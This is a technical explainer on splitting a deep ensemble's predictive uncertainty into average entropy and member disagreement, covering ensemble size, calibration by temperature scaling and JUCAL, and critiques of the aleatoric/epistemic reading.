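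$$\mathbb{E}[H(\bar p)] \approx H(\mu) - \frac{D_\infty}{M}$$

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves the expected disagreement term of M members:

$$\mathbb{E}[D_M] \approx \left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right) D_\infty$$

Two members show about 50% of the limit, five show 80%, ten show 90% and twenty show 95%.

The factor 1 − 1/M is exact for the summed variance. The summed variance equals the improvement in Brier score from averaging, so we can check the factor against published results. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* reports Brier scores for networks trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The ensemble's score improved on a single network's by 0.024 with four members, 0.029 with eight and 0.032 with fifteen. According to the factor, these improvements should be 75%, 88% and 93% of the limit approached as members are added, which fits a limit of about 0.033.

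The LMU Munich study *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* tested the effect of M on the entropies themselves. The researchers trained ten members and computed the scores for every possible set of five. For deep ensembles on CIFAR-10 with all the training data, the average entropy was 0.0480 with five members and 0.0482 with ten, while the disagreement term rose from 0.0585 to 0.0706. The rule predicts that five members show 0.8/0.9, or 89%, of the disagreement of ten, but the measured share was 83%.

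| Setting | Average entropy, M = 10 | Disagreement, M = 5 | Disagreement, M = 10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, lowest image resolution | 0.704 | 0.0339 | 0.0386 | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, full data and resolution | 0.048 | 0.0585 | 0.0706 | 83% |
| MNIST, 1% of the data, Laplace approximation | 0.009 | 0.5827 | 0.7663 | 76% |

The Laplace approximation draws its members from a bell-shaped distribution around the weights of one trained network. The researchers called their results quite robust to ensemble size, apart from some very noisy settings. That description fits the average entropy, but the disagreement term was lower with five members in all 44 settings they list.

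The rule is least accurate when members are confident but disagree. Toure and Stephens warn that the expansion becomes unreliable when a class has a small average probability but a few members give it a large one. Suppose one seed in twenty produces a member that is certain of class 2, and the others are certain of class 1. As the ensemble grows, the expected disagreement term approaches 0.199. In an ensemble of five, all members choose class 1 77% of the time, and the expected disagreement is 0.117, which is 59% of the limit instead of the 80% expected under the rule.

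If using a finite ensemble reduced every input's disagreement by the same share, the disagreement term would still rank inputs in the same order, but the entropy of the average might not. Suppose one input has an average entropy of 0.20 and a disagreement that approaches 0.30 as members are added, while another has an average entropy of 0.45 and no disagreement. With five members, the first input's entropy of the average is about 0.44, so it ranks below the second. With twenty members it is about 0.485, and the first ranks higher. Multiplying the measured disagreement by M/(M − 1), where M is the number of members, before adding it to the average entropy would remove most of this effect, except where a few members disagree strongly with the rest.

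### The ln M limit and saturation

Aldomà and colleagues argue that the ln M limit makes disagreement saturate. To illustrate this, they trained five small networks on CIFAR-10, each about 68% accurate, and tested them on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. The disagreement term rose roughly logarithmically with the average entropy.

The ln M limit probably doesn't cause that flattening. With five members and ten classes, the limit from the number of classes is tighter once the average entropy exceeds 0.693. Trained ensembles also seem to stay well below ln M on average. In the LMU Munich tables, the highest mean disagreement of a deep ensemble with ten members was 0.332, about a seventh of ln 10. Single inputs may come much closer to the limit.

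Aldomà and colleagues also describe a failure that doesn't depend on the limit. If all the members confidently predict the same wrong class on a strange input, the disagreement term is close to zero, and adding more members of the same kind won't raise it.

### When members are nearly copies

In the expansion, the disagreement term depends on the variance, so the gap between the two scores shrinks with the square of the differences between members. For example, the members (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) have a disagreement term of 0.063. If we move each two thirds of the way to their average, we get (0.8, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.3), and the term falls to 0.007. For an ensemble of near copies, the two scores are practically the same.

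BatchEnsemble, an alternative to deep ensembles, appears to have this problem. Its members share one matrix of weights per layer, and each member multiplies the matrix's rows and columns by its own learned numbers, so an extra member adds little memory. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a single network and a deep ensemble. The experiments used a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs, and each was repeated with five seeds. CIFAR-10C in the table is a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 test photographs.

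| Test images | Entropy, single network | Entropy of the average, BatchEnsemble | Entropy of the average, deep ensemble | Disagreement, BatchEnsemble | Disagreement, deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.136 | 0.002 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10C | 0.327 | 0.400 | 0.593 | 0.008 | 0.176 |
| SVHN | 0.480 | 0.495 | 0.829 | 0.010 | 0.277 |

BatchEnsemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.8%, close to the single network's 94.1% and below the deep ensemble's 95.2%. In a second experiment, on MNIST, the four BatchEnsemble members almost always predicted the same class, and their weights pointed in almost the same direction. The original BatchEnsemble study found larger benefits, but it used wider and deeper networks, trained them for much longer and did not report disagreement between members. These results may therefore not hold at larger scale.

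Averaging the predictions of several models to form each member has a similar effect. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into equal groups, ranging from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve, and treated each group's averaged prediction as one member. As the groups grew, the disagreement between them on SVHN images fell towards zero, and the disagreement term gradually became worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

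Regrouping leaves the entropy of the average exactly where it was, because the overall average still contains the same 24 networks with equal weights. Only the average entropy changes. It rises towards the entropy of the average, because each group has already absorbed the disagreement inside it. The second-order rule predicts how fast this happens. Groups of size $g$ have $1/g$ of the variance of single networks, and there are $24/g$ groups, so the disagreement between groups is about

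$$\frac{1}{g}\left(1 - \frac{g}{24}\right) D_\infty = \left(\frac{1}{g} - \frac{1}{24}\right) D_\infty$$

This is 0.958 of the limit for single networks and 0.042 for two groups of twelve, a 23-fold drop with the same networks.

Kirsch suspects that a single large network works like an ensemble, because wide layers average over many units. He trained ensembles of ten small fully connected networks on MNIST, then made the networks up to 128 times wider. The mean disagreement on test digits fell from 0.0397 to 0.0096, while accuracy stayed between 98% and 98.7%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, disagreement fell from 0.228 to 0.110, with nearly all of the drop in the first 32-fold widening.

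He also extracted ten sub-networks from one wide network by switching off different parts of its weights. They showed most of the disagreement of a real ensemble of the same width. This supports his explanation but, as he acknowledges, doesn't settle it. His procedure also rewarded the sub-networks for using different parts of the weights, so some disagreement was bound to appear. Whatever the cause, the same disagreement value means different things for narrow and wide networks, so a threshold chosen for one ensemble may not suit another.

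### Why the average of calibrated members is underconfident

The average of calibrated members, whose probabilities match the observed frequencies, is usually not calibrated. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) explains why.

An ensemble's confidence, measured as the maximum probability of its averaged prediction, is never higher than its members' mean confidence. If the members are calibrated over the whole dataset, their mean confidence equals their mean accuracy, so the ensemble's mean confidence can't exceed the members' mean accuracy. Ensembles are built to be more accurate than their members, and whenever one is, it must be underconfident.

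For two classes, *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* derives an exact version. It takes the squared error and subtracts $p(1-p)$, the squared error we would expect if the predicted probability $p$ were the true one. The result is zero for a calibrated classifier and negative for an underconfident one. Averaging lowers it by the variance of the members' predictions, summed over the two classes, so the average loses more confidence when the members disagree more.

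The same study measured the effect on CIFAR-100 using temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant, the temperature T. This makes predictions less confident when T is above 1 and more confident when T is below 1. Developers choose T on held-out labelled data. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

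| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Members, unscaled | 70.8% | 9.8% |
| Average of the unscaled members | 78.4% | 5.9% |
| Members, each with its own fitted temperature | 70.8% | 2.1% |
| Average of the scaled members | 78.4% | 13.2% |
| Average of the unscaled members, scaled afterwards | 78.4% | 3.4% |

The unscaled members were overconfident, so the loss of confidence from averaging helped, but the scaled members were not overconfident to begin with. The increase in accuracy accounts for about 7.6 of the 13.2 points, and the rest presumably comes from members that favoured different classes.

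### Calibrating before or after averaging

These results seem to favour calibrating after averaging, but the order may matter less than fitting the temperature to the averaged prediction rather than to each member separately. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* also tested one shared temperature, applied to the members before averaging but chosen to give the best averaged prediction. This left the members slightly overconfident and worked about as well as scaling afterwards. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) found nearly the same likelihood on CIFAR-100 with either order, and scaling before averaging was often slightly better.

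The order of temperature scaling and averaging matters for the uncertainty scores. Scaling after averaging changes the entropy of the average but not the members' average entropy. The difference between the two scores then no longer measures disagreement and can be negative. For example, the members (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) average to (0.75, 0.25). A temperature of 0.5 turns this into (0.9, 0.1), whose entropy of 0.325 is below the members' average entropy of 0.499.

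Temperature scaling the averaged prediction can change how its entropy ranks inputs when there are three or more classes, but not when there are two. For example, the prediction (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has an entropy of 0.950, higher than the 0.693 of (0.5, 0.5, 0). A temperature of 0.5 turns the first into (0.818, 0.091, 0.091), which has an entropy of 0.600, and leaves the second unchanged, so the ranking reverses.

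Temperature scaling the members before averaging changes both scores, and it can also change the predicted class, as *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out. For example, three members that predict (0.999, 0.001), (0.35, 0.65) and (0.1, 0.9) give class 1 an average probability of 0.483. Scaling each member with a temperature of 2 raises that average to 0.548, so the ensemble's prediction switches from class 2 to class 1.

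The rankings can change too. Suppose that on input A one member gives (0.999, 0.001) and the other gives (0.5, 0.5), while on input B both give (0.9, 0.1).

| Input | Average entropy, T = 1 | Average entropy, T = 3 | Entropy of the average, T = 1 | Entropy of the average, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.351 | 0.499 | 0.563 | 0.607 |
| B | 0.325 | 0.630 | 0.325 | 0.630 |

Both scores rate A as more uncertain before scaling and B as more uncertain after it. On A, the undecided member can't become any less confident, and the nearly certain one stays fairly confident even at T = 3, while both members on B lose most of their confidence.

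### JUCAL: one constant for confidence and one for disagreement

A single temperature makes the ensemble more confident everywhere or less confident everywhere. An ensemble may instead be underconfident on familiar inputs and overconfident on unfamiliar ones. *JUCAL* therefore fits two constants, $c_1$ and $c_2$, to an ensemble that is already trained:

1. Divide every member's logits by $c_1$, as in temperature scaling.
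2. Compute the mean of the members' logits and multiply each member's distance from it by $c_2$.
3. Apply softmax to each member's new logits and average the probabilities.
4. Repeat for a grid of values of $c_1$ and $c_2$, and keep the pair with the lowest cross-entropy on held-out labelled data.

In one formula, with $f_m$ for the logits of member $m$ and $\bar f$ for their mean, the prediction is

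$$\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar f + c_2 f_m}{c_1}\right)$$

With $c_1 = c_2 = 1$, the method is the ordinary ensemble. With $c_2 = 0$, every member has the same logits, so the method reduces to averaging logits and the disagreement term is zero. Values of $c_2$ above 1 increase existing differences between members and have no effect where the members agree.

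The second constant can move the two scores in opposite directions. For the members (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), setting $c_2 = 2$ gives (0.957, 0.043) and (0.380, 0.620). The entropy of the average rises from 0.562 to 0.635, and the average entropy falls from 0.499 to 0.421. A pair of members that both give (0.7, 0.3) stays at 0.611 on both scores. The first pair therefore changes from less uncertain to more uncertain than the second pair by the entropy of the average, but remains less uncertain by the average entropy.

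The experiments used fine-tuned language models, including versions of BERT, T5 and GPT-2, on six text classification tasks, each with the full training data and with 10% of it, giving twelve datasets. JUCAL reduced the cross-entropy of 50-member ensembles on all twelve, by up to 15%, compared with no calibration or with one temperature fitted after averaging. Five-member ensembles with JUCAL did better than 50-member ensembles without it on most datasets and metrics.

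Scaling after averaging did not change the ranking metrics. On every dataset, JUCAL and scaling before averaging both improved the AUROC for telling each class from the rest. These metrics are computed from the averaged prediction, so they don't show whether the entropy of that prediction or the average of the members' entropies is the better uncertainty score after JUCAL.

The study also split the calibrated uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts. With 50 members, the epistemic part was lower with the full training data than with 10% of it on all six tasks, while the aleatoric part showed no consistent trend. With five members, the epistemic part was lower with the full data on five of the six.

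## Reading the two scores as total and aleatoric uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, so more data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right, and more data could reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster. If she is very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, her uncertainty about rain is aleatoric. If she estimates the chance at 20% from very little data, her doubt about that estimate is epistemic.

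Many papers call the average entropy aleatoric uncertainty, the disagreement term epistemic uncertainty, and their sum, the entropy of the average, total uncertainty. If these names are accurate, choosing a score is easy, because the average entropy should be high for ambiguous inputs, the disagreement term for unfamiliar ones, and the entropy of the average for either kind.

### Where the names come from

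The formula is older than the names. Houlsby and colleagues used it in 2011 for active learning, in which a model selects the unlabelled examples that people should label next. They wanted the examples whose labels would reveal the most about the model's parameters, as the LMU Munich study *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* points out in a footnote. This purpose differs slightly from measuring how uncertain a prediction is.

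According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024), Gal's 2016 thesis stated that total uncertainty is the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part, and Gal and colleagues connected this sum to the entropy formula in 2017. Schweighofer and colleagues name Depeweg and colleagues (2018) and Smith and Gal (2018) among those who made this decomposition popular. It was still the most widely used decomposition in 2026, according to *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* by Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier.

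*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the reasoning behind the names and credits it to Depeweg and colleagues. If we knew which model was right, we would have no epistemic uncertainty, and the entropy of that model's prediction would measure the randomness of the label. Since we don't know the right model, we average this entropy over all candidate models, weighting each by its posterior probability given the training data. The rest of the total uncertainty must come from not knowing which model is right.

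### What the reading requires

The reasoning works if the members are random draws from the posterior, if one of the candidate models gives the true label probabilities, and if entropy is the right measure of uncertainty.

Deep ensembles only loosely meet the requirement that members be draws from the posterior, because their training procedure doesn't sample networks in proportion to their posterior probability. Researchers treat the members as posterior draws anyway, because deep ensembles work well in practice.

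The method of drawing members can greatly change the "aleatoric" share of the uncertainty, even when the training task and test images are the same. The LMU Munich researchers trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then gave them random polygons. In a deep ensemble, the average entropy and the disagreement term both rose. With the Laplace approximation, which draws members from around one trained network, almost all of the increase was in the disagreement term, and total uncertainty was about five times as high. When the rectangles were nearly square, so the correct class was unclear, the deep ensemble behaved roughly as the researchers expected, but most of the Laplace approximation's uncertainty was still disagreement.

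The requirement that some candidate model is right concerns the choice of model and input features. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split "a modeling convention rather than a property intrinsic to the data". For example, a classifier may be unable to predict a tomato's ripeness with certainty from black-and-white photographs, however many it is trained on. Most of this uncertainty disappears with colour photographs, so it is aleatoric only for a classifier limited to black-and-white ones.

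If no candidate model is right, there is a further source of error that the entropy formula has no term for. Mucsányi and colleagues also tested an alternative decomposition with a separate bias term for this error, but computing that term requires the true label probabilities.

Whether entropy is the right measure depends on what we want to do with the prediction. Bickford Smith and colleagues start from a decision and a loss function $\ell(a, y)$, which gives the cost of action $a$ when the outcome is $y$. The uncertainty of a prediction $p$ is the expected loss of the best action:

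$$h(p) = \min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\ell(a, y)\right]$$

If the action is to name a number and the loss is the squared error, the best action is the mean and the uncertainty is the variance. If the action is to state probabilities and the loss is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, the best action is to state $p$ and the uncertainty is the entropy of $p$. If the action is to name one class and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, the formula gives the maximum-probability score. Entropy is therefore the right measure for a forecaster who must state probabilities and wants to minimise log loss, but a system that only needs the top class has less reason to use it.

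### Hard cases

This reading works well for a coin known to be fair. Every member predicts (0.5, 0.5), so the total uncertainty is 0.693 nats, all of it aleatoric. But members that have learned nothing may make the same prediction, and then the formula labels their uncertainty aleatoric even though it comes from a lack of learning.

Now suppose that the members are spread evenly over all possible distributions, so that every chance of heads between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Statisticians often use this belief to represent complete ignorance. We would expect the uncertainty to be epistemic, since we know nothing about the coin. The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.693, but the average entropy is

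$$\bar H = \int_0^1 \left(-p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)\right) dp = 0.5$$

Under this reading, 72% of the uncertainty is therefore aleatoric and 28% is epistemic for someone who has never seen the coin. But according to the LMU Munich study, the disagreement term is largest when half of the members are certain of heads and half are certain of tails. A person with this belief already knows that the coin always lands the same way, and one toss would show which way.

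In the third case, the failure that Aldomà and colleagues describe, all the members are confident and wrong. If every member gives class 1 a probability of 0.99 and the correct answer is class 2, both entropies are 0.056 and the disagreement term is zero. If the members were exact posterior draws and one of the candidate models were right, these predictions would be wrong only about 1% of the time. If they are wrong more often, at least one of those two conditions doesn't hold, and we can't detect this from any of the scores.

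### The requirements of the LMU Munich study

The LMU Munich study lists properties that measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should have. "Belief" in the table means the distribution of the members' predictions in an infinitely large ensemble.

| Requirement | Entropy of the average | Disagreement term |
|---|---|---|
| Never negative | holds | holds |
| Zero if only one prediction is possible | not required | holds |
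| Highest if belief is even over all distributions | holds | fails |
| Higher if belief spreads out around the same average | fails | holds |
| Higher if belief shifts towards an even split | holds for two classes | not required |
| Unchanged if belief shifts but keeps its spread | not required | fails |

The entropy of the average depends only on the average, so it doesn't rise when belief spreads out if the average stays the same. Someone who thinks every chance of heads is equally likely gets the same score as someone who is sure the coin either always lands heads or always lands tails and thinks the two are equally likely. The study calls this counterintuitive, since the second person knows much more than the first, but concedes that both are equally uncertain about the next toss. The score is correct for a forecaster who has to state probabilities for that toss.

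The study also wrongly claims that the disagreement term can fall when belief spreads out around the same average. The entropy of the average stays the same, and the average entropy can't rise because entropy is concave, so their difference can't fall. The study's example goes from two members that give heads probabilities of 0.45 and 0.95 to an even spread, but this changes the average from 0.70 to 0.50. Grünefeld and colleagues repeat the claim.

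Two of the requirements also contradict each other. One is that uncertainty should rise when a belief spreads out while its average stays the same. This happens to the even belief if we replace each chance of heads $p$ by certain heads with probability $p$ and certain tails otherwise. The other is that the even belief has the highest possible uncertainty. No measure can satisfy both, so failing one of them is not a special weakness of entropy. It is still reasonable to object that the disagreement term gives complete ignorance such a low score.

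The last requirement is that the epistemic uncertainty should depend on how far apart the members are and not on where they are. Two members that give class 1 probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 have a disagreement term of 0.020. If we move them to 0.79 and 0.99, the term rises to 0.062, though they are still 0.2 apart. (The study compares an even belief over the range 0.3 to 0.7 with one over 0.45 to 0.85 and reports 0.04 and 0.08 bits. Direct calculation gives 0.039 and 0.043, so the effect is real but much smaller in that example.)

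This requirement may be wrong for a forecaster who minimises log loss. In the second pair, the predicted probability that class 1 does not occur is 21% for one member and 1% for the other, and confusing these adds more log loss than confusing 60% with 40%. Variance does satisfy the requirement, and *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) gives a variance-based split for each class.

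### What the average entropy estimates

The strongest objection to calling the average entropy "aleatoric uncertainty" is that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty. With the even belief, the average entropy is 0.5, but the actual coin's entropy may be anything from 0 for a two-headed coin to 0.693 for a fair one.

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that researchers have used "aleatoric uncertainty" for at least four different quantities:

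- the entropy of the prediction after training on infinitely many examples
- the entropy of the process that generated the training data
- the entropy of the process that generates the test data
- the average entropy of the current members

They may coincide in special cases but generally differ. "Epistemic uncertainty" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean the drop in the prediction's entropy that infinite data would bring, the entropy of the model's parameters, or the disagreement term.

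Bickford Smith and colleagues show that if a model family directly approximates the source of the test labels, the average entropy is the Bayes estimate of the entropy of those labels, and the entropy of the average is the Bayes estimate of the expected log loss. A Bayes estimate is the guess with the lowest expected error, here squared error, according to the forecaster's own beliefs. With absolute error, the best guess of the label entropy would be the median of the members' entropies instead of their mean. Neither guess is guaranteed to be close to the truth, because both depend on the forecaster's beliefs.

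The coin shows how far off a Bayes estimate can be. Start with the even belief and update it exactly on the tosses. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, let $a = h + 1$ and $b = t + 1$. The averaged prediction gives heads a probability of $a/(a+b)$, and the average entropy is

$$\bar H = S_{a+b} - \frac{a\,S_a + b\,S_b}{a+b}, \qquad S_n = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$$

| Coin and tosses | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement term | True entropy of the coin |
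|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown coin, no tosses | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 | between 0 and 0.693 |
| Fair coin, 5 heads in 10 | 0.693 | 0.653 | 0.040 | 0.693 |
| Two-headed coin, 10 heads in 10 | 0.287 | 0.252 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Two-headed coin, 100 heads in 100 | 0.055 | 0.051 | 0.004 | 0 |

This example meets all the requirements for the reading. The posterior is exact, the true chance of heads is among the candidates, and entropy suits the task of stating probabilities. The split is nearly right for the fair coin after ten tosses. For the two-headed coin, more tosses would remove all of the uncertainty, but the formula counts about 88% of it as aleatoric after ten tosses and 92% after a hundred.

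Schweighofer and colleagues accept that the average entropy is not a bound and that it depends heavily on the posterior. They defend it as the best approximation that a given posterior allows. The coin example supports this on average. If we picked many coins with evenly distributed chances of heads, the average entropy would match the coins' true entropy on average. The defence is weaker if most of the coins are two-headed, and common image datasets may be like that, because most photographs have one clearly correct label. Similarly, Bickford Smith and colleagues observe that in earlier experiments with little training data, assuming that all of the entropy was reducible would have been more accurate than using the disagreement term.

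Schweighofer and colleagues instead define aleatoric uncertainty as a property of the model that makes the prediction, and epistemic uncertainty as the additional uncertainty from using that model rather than the true one. These definitions avoid any claim about the randomness of the world, but under them we can't conclude from a high average entropy that more data wouldn't help.

The LMU Munich researchers also doubt that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. At the start of learning, ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty would both be at their maximum. If they share a scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves zero for the aleatoric part, even if the labels are random. The difference would therefore be at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty, approaching it as the training data grows. To avoid this, we would have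 to give up either the common scale or the requirement that the parts add up.

Bickford Smith and colleagues prefer to ask how much a specific amount of new data would reduce the uncertainty. The reduction depends on which data we collect and how the model learns from it. A thousand more daytime photographs may do little for a classifier that fails at night, while a hundred night photographs might help a lot. The single number for epistemic uncertainty doesn't account for which data we collect.

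### Effects of more data and more noise

If the names were accurate, training on more data would reduce the disagreement term but would not change the aleatoric uncertainty of the test images. Mucsányi and colleagues trained deep ensembles on 10% and on all of the CIFAR-10 training images and computed the scores on the same test set each time.

| Training data | Average entropy | Disagreement term |
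|---|---|---|
| 10% of CIFAR-10 | 0.235 | 0.161 |
| All of CIFAR-10 | 0.084 | 0.037 |

The disagreement term fell by 77%, but the average entropy also fell, by 64%. So at least 0.151 of the 0.235 nats of supposedly irreducible uncertainty was reducible. Most of the other methods in the benchmark showed the same pattern.

The LMU Munich study had similar results with training sets ranging from 1% to 100% of the data. In three of four combinations of dataset and method, the average entropy started high and fell, although the researchers had expected it to approach its final value from below.

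They also made the task noisier by lowering the image resolution. The average entropy rose, as it should. The disagreement term of the deep ensembles stayed low and almost constant, even when the images were only 3×3 pixels and accuracy had dropped sharply. The researchers had expected some increase, because noisier data makes the boundary between the classes harder to learn. Giving each member more capacity lowered the average entropy considerably, though the images were no less ambiguous.

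### How strongly the two parts correlate

Even if the names are inexact, the two parts could still be useful if they ranked inputs differently. Mucsányi and colleagues ran the largest test of this, reimplementing nineteen uncertainty methods and evaluating them on thirteen tasks using ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods, including deep ensembles of five networks, produce a set or a distribution of predictions for each input, and the researchers computed up to fourteen scores from the same predictions. The other seven methods return a single number.

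For ImageNet, they started from a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network, and trained each method for 50 more epochs. One method had memory and stability problems at this scale, which left eighteen methods. For CIFAR-10, they trained a wide residual network from scratch. They tuned each method's settings on validation data and repeated the best version with five seeds, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the results.

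They then calculated the rank correlation between the average entropy and the disagreement term over the test images. This correlation is 1 if both scores put the images in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. On ImageNet it was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is inevitable. Ambiguous photographs are rarer than clear ones in ImageNet, so networks should be more uncertain about them both because they are ambiguous and because the networks were trained on fewer of them. To estimate this inevitable correlation, the researchers used photographs that several people had labelled. They took the entropy of the people's labels as the true aleatoric uncertainty and compared it with the disagreement among the model's predictions, measured as their mean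 divergence from their geometric mean. The rank correlation was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10.

These figures may be too low. All annotators agreed on many photographs, which produces ties, and the amount of disagreement on the others is noisy. Both effects reduce any correlation with the human labels. The researchers also found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the uncertainty of a single ordinary network and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the training classes. Two useful scores can therefore rank the images in this dataset very differently.

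The researchers suspect that the correlation is high because both parts come from the same logits. On an easy photograph, every member is nearly certain of the same class, so both parts are close to zero. If most photographs are easy, this alone could produce a strong correlation. The correlation also matters for the choice between the two main scores, because if the average entropy and the disagreement term rank inputs in nearly the same order, their sum, the entropy of the average, will mostly rank them that way too.

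Corrupting the photographs did not separate the parts much. Mild corruptions such as blur lowered the correlations on ImageNet only slightly. On CIFAR-10, the shallow ensemble, a network with one shared body and several output layers, had the lowest correlation on clean photographs. Its correlation rose when the photographs were corrupted.

The researchers also tested each part on the other's task. The average entropy should be better at predicting how much human annotators disagree about an image, but the disagreement term also did notably well. Detecting corrupted photographs is supposed to be an epistemic task, but the average entropy was almost always better at it than the disagreement term. No method predicted human disagreement very well. Even with each method's best score, nearly all rank correlations with the entropy of the human labels were between 0.37 and 0.46.

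Aldomà and colleagues also found that the two parts, average entropy and disagreement, rose together. They compared test sets with different shares of unfamiliar SVHN digits. At the same average entropy, mean disagreement was lower in test sets with more of these digits.

The two scores may be much less correlated on inputs very different from the training data. Schweighofer and colleagues trained ten-member ensembles on CIFAR-10 and compared their uncertainty measures on CIFAR-10 test images and on LSUN, a set of scene photographs. On CIFAR-10, the entropy of the average and the average entropy belonged to the same block of highly correlated measures. On LSUN, correlations were very low overall, except between a few closely related measures of disagreement.

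These results don't necessarily conflict. Mild blur leaves a photograph recognisable, while a scene from LSUN usually belongs to none of the ten classes. The two groups also used different rank correlation coefficients, and the one Schweighofer and colleagues chose usually gives lower values, but the contrast between the two test sets in their experiment doesn't depend on that choice. The two scores are likely to behave similarly on familiar inputs, and any large difference should appear on unfamiliar ones.

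### Choosing training examples

Houlsby and colleagues introduced the split for active learning, so active learning should be a favourable test for the disagreement term. Labelling a photograph on which the members confidently disagree should show which of them are wrong, whereas labelling an ambiguous photograph teaches the model little because its label is partly random.

Schweighofer and colleagues tested this with five small convolutional networks. On MNIST, the networks started with 20 labelled digits, two from each class. In each round, the researchers labelled the five images with the highest score, added them to the training set and trained new networks. The disagreement term worked better than the other epistemic measures, but the entropy of the average worked equally well, and the average entropy worked as well or nearly as well. Until the training set had about 100 images, choosing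 images at random worked better than any of the scores. The researchers suspect that networks trained on so few examples are too poorly determined to give a useful signal.

The disagreement term did less well on Fashion-MNIST, where both the entropy of the average and the average entropy beat it. The networks started with 1,000 labelled images and received 15 more in each round. Random choice was about as good as the epistemic measures up to roughly 1,500 images and slightly better after that. The results varied more between runs than on MNIST, even though the researchers repeated the experiment ten times instead of five.

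Bickford Smith and colleagues report the opposite order in their own experiments, where the disagreement term selected better training examples than the entropy of the average. This surprised them because the disagreement term was the worse estimate of how much the entropy would eventually fall. They explain that each round of active learning adds only a few labels, so what matters is how much the next label will reveal about the parameters, not the effect of infinite data.

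They checked this explanation with simple models that allow exact calculation, trained on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples. The disagreement term was closer to the true information gain from the next label than to the eventual fall in entropy. Both errors shrank with more training data. They do not claim this holds in general, and the Fashion-MNIST result suggests that it may not be enough to make disagreement the better choice. They also note that the disagreement term concerns the parameters, many of which may not affect the predictions we care about, and that choosing examples for their effect on those predictions can work better.

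## Other ways to split an ensemble's uncertainty

The entropy split depends on which model makes the prediction, what stands in for the unknown true probabilities, and which loss measures the gap between the two. Most alternatives change one of these choices.

### Uncertainty as a cross-entropy with the true model

Schweighofer and colleagues start from a quantity that nobody can compute, the cross-entropy between the probabilities $p$ that a system predicts with and the true label probabilities $p^*$:

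$$-\sum_k p_k \ln p^*_k = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

They call the left side total uncertainty, the entropy of $p$ its aleatoric part, and the KL divergence its epistemic part. The epistemic part is zero if $p$ equals $p^*$.

To get a number, we have to decide which model predicts. There are three options:

- **A:** one fixed model, such as a network that a developer has downloaded
- **B:** the averaged prediction
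- **C:** a member drawn at random, with a new draw for every prediction

We also need a stand-in for the true model, again with three options:

- **1:** one reference model
- **2:** the averaged prediction
- **3:** every member in turn, with the results averaged

Some systems already use option 1. In speculative decoding, a small language model proposes words and a large one checks them, so the large model serves as the truth. The reference can also be an older version of the same system, if the developer wants to know how far the new version departs from it.

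The table shows the measures from all nine combinations for the unequal pair of members, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). The first member is the fixed model in row A, and the second is the reference model in column 1. Each cell shows the total as the aleatoric part plus the epistemic part, in nats and rounded.

| Predicting model | 1: reference model | 2: averaged prediction | 3: every member |
|---|---|---|---|
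| A: fixed model | 0.551 = 0.325 + 0.226 | 0.398 = 0.325 + 0.072 | 0.438 = 0.325 + 0.113 |
| B: averaged prediction | 0.612 = 0.562 + 0.050 | 0.562 = 0.562 + 0 | 0.633 = 0.562 + 0.071 |
| C: random member | 0.612 = 0.499 + 0.113 | 0.562 = 0.499 + 0.063 | 0.633 = 0.499 + 0.134 |

The aleatoric part depends only on the predicting model, so it is the same across each row. The cross-entropy is linear in $p$, so averaging it over the members gives the same result as averaging the members' predictions first. Rows B and C therefore have equal totals.

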